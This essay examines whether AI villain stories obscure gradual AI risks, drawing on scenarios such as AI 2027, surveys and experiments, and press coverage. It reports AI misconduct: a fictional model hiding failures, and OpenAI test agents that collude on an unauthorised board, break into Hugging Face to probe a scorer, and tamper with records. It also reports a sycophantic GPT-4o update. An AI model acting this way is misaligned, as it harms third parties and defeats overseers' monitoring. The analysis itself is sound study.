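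In one ending the committee carries on, and Agent-4's successors eventually kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, OpenBrain discovers the misalignment and shuts Agent-4 down, according to *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same project. Unlike in *2001*, removing the villain doesn't remove the danger, because the few people who control the next AI now have more power than any government in history.

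*AI 2027* also explains how its villain, Agent-4, comes about. OpenBrain trains its models to follow a written list of rules, but can't check whether they have internalised the rules or only learned to appear as if they had. In a few staged tests, the early model Agent-1 hides evidence that it failed at a task to get a better rating. Several models later, the same process produces Agent-4. A reader who follows this explanation learns about badly specified goals from a story about a scheming AI, which critics of villain stories tend to assume is unlikely.

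Rodriguez and Cox wrote in 2026 that millions of people had read *AI 2027*, including the American vice-president, JD Vance. Its villain, Agent-4, may help explain its popularity. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, published in 2021, stopped before any takeover and reached far fewer people. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which appeared a few months before *AI 2027*, has no villain and is much less famous.

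But these comparisons can't isolate the villain's effect. The 2021 scenario came out before ChatGPT, when few people were interested, and *Gradual Disempowerment* is an academic paper. *AI 2027* had a date in its title, a co-author who had worked at OpenAI and had a good forecasting record, and praise from Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field. Scott Alexander also rewrote the text in what his co-authors call an "engaging style". He had made Moloch memorable too, so a good writer may matter as much as a named enemy.

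The *AI 2027* website emphasises the scenario's detail. It explains that hardly anyone had described a plausible path to superintelligence, so the scenario was developed by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and restarted after a complete draft was thrown away. The finished text gives OpenBrain's 2026 revenue ($35 billion) and the electricity its computers need (6 gigawatts). Ngo's complaint about Christiano's post would not apply to it. Someone could write a gradual scenario in the same way, with dates, figures and a ministry whose staff shrinks by a tenth each year, and compare how many people finish each one.

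Kokotajlo's project has since moved away from a single dominant AI. In the 2026 scenario, OpenBrain has two rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. The plot still centres on AI characters, but now several superhuman AIs compete.

### Where are the protesters?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) analyses Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's gradual scenarios in depth and argues that they leave out too much of society. Jedlička, who works at the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that every feedback loop in them makes matters worse. In these scenarios, people lose their jobs, privacy and influence, and almost nobody organises to stop it.

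History suggests that people would resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička expects bigger conflicts as AI spreads, perhaps between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on it, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and absorb shocks differently. On this point he thinks *AI 2027* may be closer to reality, since its plot includes an arms race and domestic political conflict. In that scenario, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026.

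His criticism is fairer to some scenarios than to others. Christiano had already included populist movements for reform and countries that slow down, though neither succeeds. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that the same incentives weaken every institution people might use. In Kasirzadeh's story, people riot, but only after the power goes out.

*Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests a reply to the historical examples. The Hollywood writers could win concessions because the studios still needed them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, strikes become less effective as automation spreads, so people would have to resist while employers and governments still depended on them. The machine-breakers don't support Jedlička's argument much either, because, as he acknowledges, their direct impact was often short-lived. His stronger point is that nobody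 can know in advance which protests will fail, and a scenario in which all of them fail needs to explain why.

Jedlička proposes the term *social singularity* for a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect superhuman AI, whether or not it arrives. He models this on a bank run. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and cause it to fail. With AI, belief could have the opposite effect, because people who believe a frightening forecast may act to stop it from coming true.

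People who write scenarios could influence the events they describe. *AI 2027* was presented as an attempt at accuracy, not a recommendation. A follow-up by the same team, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes what the team thinks should happen, according to Rodriguez and Cox. In it, the United States and China make a verifiable deal, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade of work on safety. If *AI 2027* helped to bring about such a deal, its forecast would be wrong because readers took it seriously.

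Conflict would also make the gradual scenarios easier to tell, and Critch's 2021 story contains a good one. In its third version, some people ask their government to shut down the automated companies. The government finds that it could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them to survive. Critch covers this in a single sentence, but a novelist could write about both sides, each with good reasons, and a minister who has to choose between them.

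## Do villain stories make gradual risks harder to see?

A novel about Critch's civil war would compete with more than forty years of *Terminator* films. Critics fear that such films make slower dangers harder to see. Some academics that Chubb and colleagues interviewed agreed, though this was only their opinion.

Gradual harms might be just as hard to see for someone who has never watched a film about a robot, so the difficulty alone isn't evidence that films contribute to it. A researcher would have to show that people who watch these films notice gradual harms less than they otherwise would.

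### Why slow harms are easy to miss

Gradual risks are probably hard to see with or without villain stories. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) discusses harm that builds up through many ordinary uses of AI. It describes a hypothetical user who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who checked the answers one at a time might approve them all. Over many conversations, though, the chatbot may learn which explanations the user accepts and keep supplying them, until he finds it hard to consider any others.

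This story contains no event that a journalist could report or a tester could reproduce. The cause is also uncertain, because the user may have already been growing isolated when he turned to the chatbot. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 people become more isolated in a given year, and heavy use of a chatbot raises this to 110. None of the 110 could show that he was one of the extra ten. A study comparing users with non-users would need nearly 15,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

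Much of the evidence Li and colleagues cite comes from research on social media. In one study, people who received approval for expressing moral outrage became more likely to express it again. In another, social media use went with better moods in some teenagers and worse moods in others, so an average close to zero could hide both. Li and colleagues use these findings to decide what to look for in chatbots but don't claim that chatbots have the same effects. They also cite a four-week chatbot experiment in which the types of use researchers assigned made no significant difference to participants' well-being. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

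Li and colleagues call the underestimation of such harms *trajectory neglect*. They think it happens when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single answers and identifiable incidents. This can happen without the influence of villain stories. An engineered pandemic is vivid without a machine villain, and a tester who examines only single answers will miss a slow change in the user. Villain films could make the neglect worse, but Li and colleagues have no data on fiction.

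### What extinction headlines do to other worries

The best evidence on whether one fear displaces another is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 British participants in the second. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across topics.

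Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and, in the later experiments, how likely those harms were and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines raised the rating of AI's capacity for existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower the ratings of immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised the rating of AI's capacity for immediate harm by 0.18 points.

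One result did support the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. With that many, three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if none were true. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed significance. In the third and largest experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily have been chance.

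The published figures imply a margin of error for the third experiment that runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible. The simple average of the second and third experiments is a fall of about 0.15 points out of ten.

This is good evidence about headlines, but a film differs from a headline in ways that could matter. A film lasts two hours, presents the danger as a character and may make viewers care about the people it threatens. Viewers also know the film is invented, so they may not apply it to real technology. And an existential-risk headline doesn't necessarily describe a villain. A newspaper could summarise Critch's story, in which competing companies use up the oxygen, under the headline "AI could end humanity".

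The control group is also a problem because most of its members had probably known about *The Terminator* for years. The experiments therefore measure only the effect of reading five more headlines on people who already knew many stories about dangerous machines. If decades of films had already made biased hiring software seem trivial, both groups would think it trivial, and the experiments would find no difference.

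### What people say they are afraid of

In the largest recent American survey of worries about AI, a machine takeover came last. It should have come near the top if villain films had shaped most people's idea of AI. Anthropic (2026) commissioned the polling firm YouGov to ask 51,993 people about twenty possible harms in November and December 2025. Job loss worried 64% of them, misinformation worried 52%, and 56% worried about "cognitive dependency", in which people can no longer think for themselves. A rogue AI that destroys civilisation worried 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*.

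Anthropic sells AI, so other surveys are a useful check. Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026) reports that 86% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation in May, 82% about job loss and 81% about bias. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, a study by Travis M., misinformation, scams and authoritarian control topped a list of sixteen concerns. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* covers Chapman University's annual survey of fears, which asked about AI for the first time this year. In that survey, 51.9% were afraid of AI harming politics and 49.7% of AI harming the economy. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) notes that more people feared these harms than feared climate change.

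Anthropic's survey came before this year's warnings about rogue AI agents, and fear of the machines themselves now looks far more common. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in late September 2026, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The gap between 27% and 73% doesn't measure change, because the questions were different and it is easier to be "somewhat concerned" about a possible future threat than to call it a personal worry.

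The new fear doesn't seem to have replaced the old ones. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found in June that 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

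People also worry more about other people than about machines. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52% chose humans who use AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order two weeks earlier. Most people evidently aren't preoccupied with a rogue AI like Skynet, but that doesn't refute the critics, because a person who uses AI to hurt others is a villain too. Both of Quinnipiac's options named a culprit, so someone mainly worried about ten lenders buying the same credit model had no suitable answer.

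The longer lists have the same problem. Job loss and dependency are gradual, and dependency is close to accumulated delegation. But correlated failure and institutional drift aren't among the leading worries in any of these surveys, and respondents can't choose a harm that the pollster didn't list. A person may also fear losing a job without having thought about the loss of political influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

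Two results in Anthropic's survey fit the idea that gradual harms are hard for the people affected to notice. Among people who used AI every day at work, 46% worried about dependency, compared with 62% of those who never used it at work. About a third of the people who weren't worried said they would feel significant disruption if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a fifth of those who were worried. The people who rely on AI most may have stopped noticing their reliance, but they may also have learned what it can't do, or may just like new technology.

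These polls cannot show whether films make gradual risks harder to see, because nobody knows how the same people would have answered if films like *The Terminator* had never been made. They do rule out the strongest version of the claim, that the public can think of nothing but killer robots.

### Do specialists have the same blind spot?

Ordinary people's worries matter less if the experts who advise governments are focusing on the wrong risks. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews academic work on existential risk from AI and concludes that much of it has the faults critics find in villain stories. The three researchers searched two large journal databases in September 2024 and found 233 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant records, they had 81 peer-reviewed papers, and at least two researchers read each one.

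Many of the papers compare machines with humans and present them as rivals. Quite a few define dangerous AI by consciousness, self-awareness or some other inner state. Almost none discuss what an AI would need to exist, such as chips, electricity, investment and a company that owns it. Bareis and colleagues say the papers instead present AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities keep growing.

They mention a few exceptions, including a commentary by Leggett that describes the "corporate market machine" as a superintelligence that already exists and manipulates people for profit. Chiang and Stross said something similar about corporations. Bareis and colleagues found only one paper among the 81 that directly addressed the power of the big technology companies.

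The review's search terms, which included "existential risk", "human extinction", "uncontrollable AI" and "rogue AI", explain part of this result. A paper on lenders that share a credit model would probably use none of these phrases. The two databases also leave out blog posts such as Christiano's, and the search took place before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared and before a journal published Kasirzadeh's article on accumulative risk. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that critical voices seem to publish elsewhere. They also describe most of their findings with words like "many" and "almost no", so readers can't tell how large the neglect is.

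The review therefore shows neglect in one academic literature, but not among specialists in general. The *International AI Safety Report*, which a panel chaired by Yoshua Bengio prepares for governments, has three main categories of risk: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which include effects on jobs. Being included in the report doesn't guarantee that systemic risks will get attention or money.

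Distraction may be more of a problem for institutions than for individuals. A person can worry about both extinction and hiring software, but a committee with time for ten hearings has to divide them between the two. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction. It counts the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open how talk of existential risk affects funding, expertise and regulation.

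*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also casts doubt on the institutional version. In one form of the argument, talk of extinction attracts investment by making AI sound powerful, and the excitement draws attention away from present harms. But the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and may also have caused the talk of extinction. Nor does more investment necessarily mean less attention to present harms.

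Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. They treat this as a sign that such stories now shape policy. Yet in 2024 the European Union passed a law that classes software for selecting job applicants as high-risk. Her warning evidently didn't prevent that, though nobody can say what the law would have contained without the warning.

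### In defence of the *Terminator* comparison

Some people who worry about AI think the problem is the opposite of the one critics describe. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a pseudonymous writer called skluug complained that experts keep telling journalists the danger is nothing like *Terminator*, although many of these experts fear roughly what the film depicts, which is that people may build an AI that is more powerful than they are and may not share their goals.

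The dialogue in the first two Terminator films shows no hatred of humanity, according to skluug, though experts often say the story is wrong because its machines hate people. In the first film, Skynet decides that all people are a threat. In the second, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it fights back. Safety researchers give much the same reason for expecting a real AI to resist shutdown, since a system that has been switched off can't achieve whatever goal it has.

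This correction is fair, and it shows that a villain needn't be malicious. *Terminator* is still a villain-centred story because Skynet intends to kill people, but Skynet's motive is closer to the research than many researchers admit.

The argument about communication is also persuasive. An expert who says "it's not like *Terminator*" and then describes machines that wipe out humanity will leave listeners wondering whether they have misunderstood. The Vox article that misread Christiano had told its readers that AI disaster wouldn't look like the film. Fiction can also help a cause. skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks two films about asteroids and comets, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, helped win political support for tracking such objects, soon after people had seen a comet hit Jupiter.

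However, the defence covers only one kind of danger. *Terminator* is worth mentioning when discussing an AI that seizes power, because the two are similar, but it doesn't help explain why an auditor who checks lenders one at a time will miss a mistake they all share. A comet, the threat in both *Don't Look Up* and *Deep Impact*, lacks most of what makes gradual harm hard to film, so we can't infer from the success of *Deep Impact* whether a villain film would make its audience more or less alert to such harm.

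### One story, filmed twice

An experiment could test this directly by randomly assigning people to watch a villain film, a film about a systemic failure or an unrelated film, then asking them several weeks later which AI risks concern them most. The delay matters because the effects of the climate stories that Schneider-Mayerson and his colleagues tested were no longer detectable after a month.

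Researchers could test this by filming one story twice, once with a villain and once without, and showing each version to a different group. Critch's production web would suit this well. In one version, an AI would secretly plot to take over the companies, while in the other, each company would automate to keep up with its competitors and nobody would plan the result. The actors, length and ending could stay the same. Comparing *The Terminator* with a drama about accounting software would be a poor test, because the films differ in almost everything. Researchers would ideally film two or three different stories, since the results from one might reflect only the peculiarities of its script.

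After watching, participants should first answer an open question, such as what might go wrong with AI in the next twenty years, because a list would remind them of harms they had forgotten. They could then rate how worried they are about each harm on a list and rank the harms. The list should include some harms that neither film mentions, such as biased hiring software, because critics say that a villain makes people overlook other dangers, and a question about the film's plot wouldn't test that.

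Researchers would need both the ratings and the ranking. Suppose a woman rates her worry about job loss at 7 out of 10 and about a takeover at 5. If the villain film raises her takeover rating to 8, job loss falls to second place in her ranking, although she is as worried about it as before. The film would have hidden job loss from her only if her rating for it fell, or if she stopped mentioning jobs when asked the open question. The change in ranking alone could still matter to a politician with time for only one bill.

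A final task could test whether people recognise a diffuse failure, which surveys of worry mostly don't measure. Participants would read a short account of an applicant turned down by ten lenders, then say what had probably gone wrong and what they would do about it. If those who had seen the villain version were more likely to look for a culprit and less likely to ask whether the lenders used the same model, that would be the strongest evidence so far for the critics' view.

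If half the people who saw the unrelated film mentioned a gradual harm in answer to the open question, the researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45% among viewers of the villain version. If 30% dropped out before the second survey, they would have to recruit about 6,700 people in all. Paying each of them $24 for two hours would cost about $160,000, not including the cost of making the films.

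If people who watched the villain version were less concerned about gradual harms than people who watched the unrelated film, the charge would be right. If those two groups were equally concerned but the systemic version raised concern, villain films would not be making gradual harms harder to see, though film-makers would be missing a chance to draw attention to them. If both versions raised concern about all AI harms, as the extinction headlines did slightly in the first experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, critics of AI might want more villain films.

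Even a clear result would only show how one more film affects people who have grown up with many. Researchers could compare people who had seen few films about AI with people who had seen a lot, but these groups would differ in other ways. Individual answers also wouldn't show how a film affects a government. A survey of what viewers of *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* ranked first a month later could have entirely missed the drama's effect on ministers.

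## How does the press tell real AI accidents?

People also learn about AI from the news, and in July 2026 journalists reported an accident that sounded like a film plot. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could exploit software flaws. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Five weeks later, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers each published an investigation, so readers can compare the first headlines with the findings.

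### "Rogue" and its critics

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the break-in under a title that blamed no one and described the two companies as partnering to address a "security incident during model evaluation". The next day, Cameron (2026) wrote in Scientific American, in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, that the agent "ran amok" and freed itself from confinement. Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) quoted a security executive who compared today's models to octopuses and to Houdini. IO+'s *AI agents on the loose* (2026) began by saying that the incident sounded like the plot of a science fiction film, but went on to explain that the agents were chasing a test score.

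Writing in the same magazine on the same day as Cameron, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* whether "rogue" was the right word. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told him it wasn't, because the agent had cheated to do what OpenAI asked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than malice. Häggström reports in *Going rogue* that by 25 July another article had a headline denying that the models had gone rogue at all.

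Woodward and Hobbhahn disagree more about whether "rogue" describes a motive or a behaviour than about the facts. A headline is too short to explain which sense applies, and a reader who knows Skynet will probably assume a motive.

### A rule that wasn't in force

Two accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarised the company's technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

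METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Cameron, Geo News and Stokel-Walker had all described a single agent. They could hardly have known otherwise, since Hugging Face had itself referred to "an autonomous AI agent system". But until OpenAI described the message board in early August, many readers had been told of an AI acting alone, as in most fiction, where Osawa and colleagues found that AIs rarely act as a crowd.

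The early accounts of the motive were also slightly wrong. Stokel-Walker and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* both said that the agent wanted the hidden answers to the test. According to METR, the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marks the test. OpenAI had unknowingly given many of the agents unsolvable tasks. The agents had found a way to produce the right answers anyway, but they had read that the scorer would also check their method, so they looked for clues about how the scorer worked.

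OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. Hundreds of agents had broken into another company to get round a rule that wasn't in force, and OpenAI reports that doing so did not raise their scores. OpenAI treats the cheating as a case of specification gaming and illustrates its summary with an animation of the CoastRunners boat. The misunderstanding about the scorer is more like the errors in Dickson's memos than the plot of a *Terminator* film.

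OpenAI's figures make the cause look even more ordinary. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping, which suggests that it hadn't rewarded this enough before.

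The company also describes its own lapses. It ran this test without the safeguards that protect its public products and without the monitors that read an agent's written reasoning. It says those monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this behaviour was. Staff made some repairs, and the tests resumed.

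This only partly resembles the drift Vaughan described at NASA, where engineers and managers studied the damage together and accepted it. At OpenAI, the warning seems not to have reached the people who most needed it. This account also comes from OpenAI itself. METR did not assess the company's safeguards, because their agreement excluded them and mainly covered what the agents did. A journalist who read only METR's report would therefore learn a lot about the agents but little about the managers.

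### Where the ordinary explanation falls short

Some of the reassuring coverage was wrong too. In a July article on what was known so far, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". But OpenAI later quoted an agent's reasoning during the attack, including "This is arguably unauthorized." METR concluded that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it as unethical and outside their task.

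Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. The 700 attackers were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's tests, but METR's count covers only agents that used the board, so it doesn't show what the others would have done there. Some agents refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

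Specification gaming explains why an agent would cheat on its own test, but not why it would help others cheat. METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the other agents. OpenAI thinks this cooperation came from training its models to work together. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's data also showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions. In the cases METR saw, the aim was to fool the automatic scorer rather than people, though a false record would mislead both.

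Several agents organised the attack, but no single one directed it. The agent that coordinated much of the earlier research into cheating the scorer sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. By the day the attack began in earnest, its share had fallen to about 5%, and other organisers had become more active. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others. A writer could make a villain of any one organiser, but hundreds of other agents would still have been looking for ways to cheat if someone had switched that one off.

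*The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that in one sense the AI only did what OpenAI told it to do, but argues that people who play the incident down as anything other than "a misaligned AI going rogue" miss the point. This argument is a fair reply to Woodward, since an instruction to pass a test doesn't normally include permission to attack a third party.

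Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild* explains specification gaming accurately but ends with the wrong reassurance. Its example is a navigation app that sends a car across a playground because that is the quickest way to the airport. It then tells readers they can sleep easy, partly because such incidents usually happen inside controlled settings, but the agents that reached Hugging Face had left their test environments.

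### Does "rogue" let the company off?

In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, calls the word a "convenient framing" that excuses OpenAI while making its models look extremely powerful. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the companies seemed to suggest the model was to blame. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) criticised the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for describing the agents as a civilisation and a conspiracy. She thought such language drew attention away from OpenAI's human failures.

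Khlaaf also says basic engineering could have prevented the incident, and OpenAI's admission about its monitors supports that claim. Her claim that the models have no autonomy is harder to accept after METR's findings, because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to organise themselves.

Headlines don't consistently excuse OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* used the word "rogue", but "blamed" shows that the explanation comes from someone with an interest in it. After the August reports, several headlines presented OpenAI itself as the culprit, including Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) still called the breach a "rogue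 AI incident" that day, less than three weeks after an editor at the same magazine questioned the phrase.

A writer can also personify a frightening machine as part of the case against the company that made it. The Los Angeles Times commentary *What we learned about AI last week should terrify all of us* (2026) calls AI "sneaky" and quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that models are now "doing felonies by themselves". It then argues, again drawing on Russell, that AI is only a product and governments can regulate it. It asks readers to imagine Boeing selling tickets for a six-winged jet before testing whether it could fly.

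Anthropic disclosed a smaller case on 30 July, when it said its Claude models had breached three organisations. It traced the breaches to misconfigured evaluations, which points to the people who set up the tests. Anadolu Agency's headline, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, presented the models as the actors. Both accounts are accurate, but a reader who sees only the headline may ask how to restrain Claude rather than who checks the test settings.

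### The update that flattered people

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then talked to, and withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had begun to flatter people and agree with almost anything. The failure involved no break-in. Users posted screenshots of the chatbot praising terrible ideas.

OpenAI explained in May that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal keeping flattery in check. A thumbs-up is an imperfect proxy for a good answer because people sometimes prefer praise to good advice. Suppose 70% of users approve when the chatbot praises their business plan, and 50% approve when it points out the flaw. Training on those ratings favours praise, even if nobody at the company wants it.

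Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But the automatic tests looked good, users in a small trial seemed to like it, and the release checks did not include a specific test for flattery. The people in charge gave the good results more weight than the testers' vague warning and released the model, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision. Several reasonable changes to the model had combined to cause harm.

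This is close to the mundane failure that critics of villain stories want people to notice, yet even this is usually described as a human vice. Researchers call the behaviour *sycophancy*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the updates had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". The word is useful because readers know at once what the chatbot did, but it suggests that the chatbot wanted to please, when the behaviour came from training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

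Journalists could also quote the flattery. The ten lenders with a shared credit model would send ordinary rejection letters to people who had never met, and no single letter would look odd in a screenshot.

### How often do journalists write this way?

Counts of humanlike wording in the news vary widely. In *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues compared a year of research abstracts on language technology with news articles from the same period. They found some humanlike description of AI in 88% of the news articles and 74% of the abstracts, so it is common among researchers as well as journalists.

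In *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) studied 18,032 articles that 15 outlets published between 2022 and 2024. They concluded that language crediting AI with a mind was present but not dominant, and that it varied more between outlets than between regions. News From The States reports that Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune, who teach English at Iowa State University, found less of this language than they expected. They looked at verbs in context and decided that writing that a program "learns" doesn't always mean treating it as a person.

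These results conflict less than they seem to. An 800-word article that says once that a model "understands" a question can count towards the 88%, even if it otherwise describes the model as a tool. A reader's impression may depend more on where the word appears, since many people see only the headline.

Wording can affect how much people blame an AI. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) had people read about an AI that gave dangerous health advice. One version presented the AI as acting by itself, the other as an instrument. People with little experience of AI held it more responsible in the first version, but experienced people did not. Readers can blame the AI more without blaming the company less, as in the Los Angeles Times commentary.

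### Writing about it differently

Some journalists have begun to criticise their own profession's coverage of AI. In *'Going rogue'*, published in Fortune, Ahmed (2026) asked whether it was time to stop talking about faulty models as if they were people. Parker Molloy had already argued in *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* that humanlike headlines turn products into "fall guys" for their makers. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism is breaking our ability to judge AI* admits that its own site was among the outlets that reported a chatbot's output as though it were an official statement.

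The Associated Press warned journalists in September that "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want, or understand." The agency advises them to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect, according to Anika Collier Navaroli's Columbia Journalism Review column, *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*.

This advice works for most stories, but it is hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack. METR's most surprising finding is that the agents "believed" something false about the scorer. A reporter could avoid that verb by writing that the agents' messages described a check that OpenAI had never installed, which is accurate and only a little longer. But a reporter who refused to discuss the agents' reasoning at all would have to leave out why they attacked.

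Headline writers can handle blame more easily. A headline such as "OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in a test without its usual safeguards" lets them report what the machines did and what the company failed to do, without implying that the machines rebelled.

Navaroli's own explanation compares the machine to a child in her family who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password. She writes that the child hadn't escaped containment or attained superintelligence, but was just good at spotting patterns and highly motivated. The comparison makes such language sound silly, but it still personifies the machine, as a clever child instead of a rebel. Reporters, researchers, company executives and even critics of personification use it to explain what a machine did, so it isn't confined to fiction. In the news, however, it competes with other accounts of the same event. OpenAI published an incident report,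 which Skynet's makers never do in the films, and within hours Axios used it for a headline about the company.
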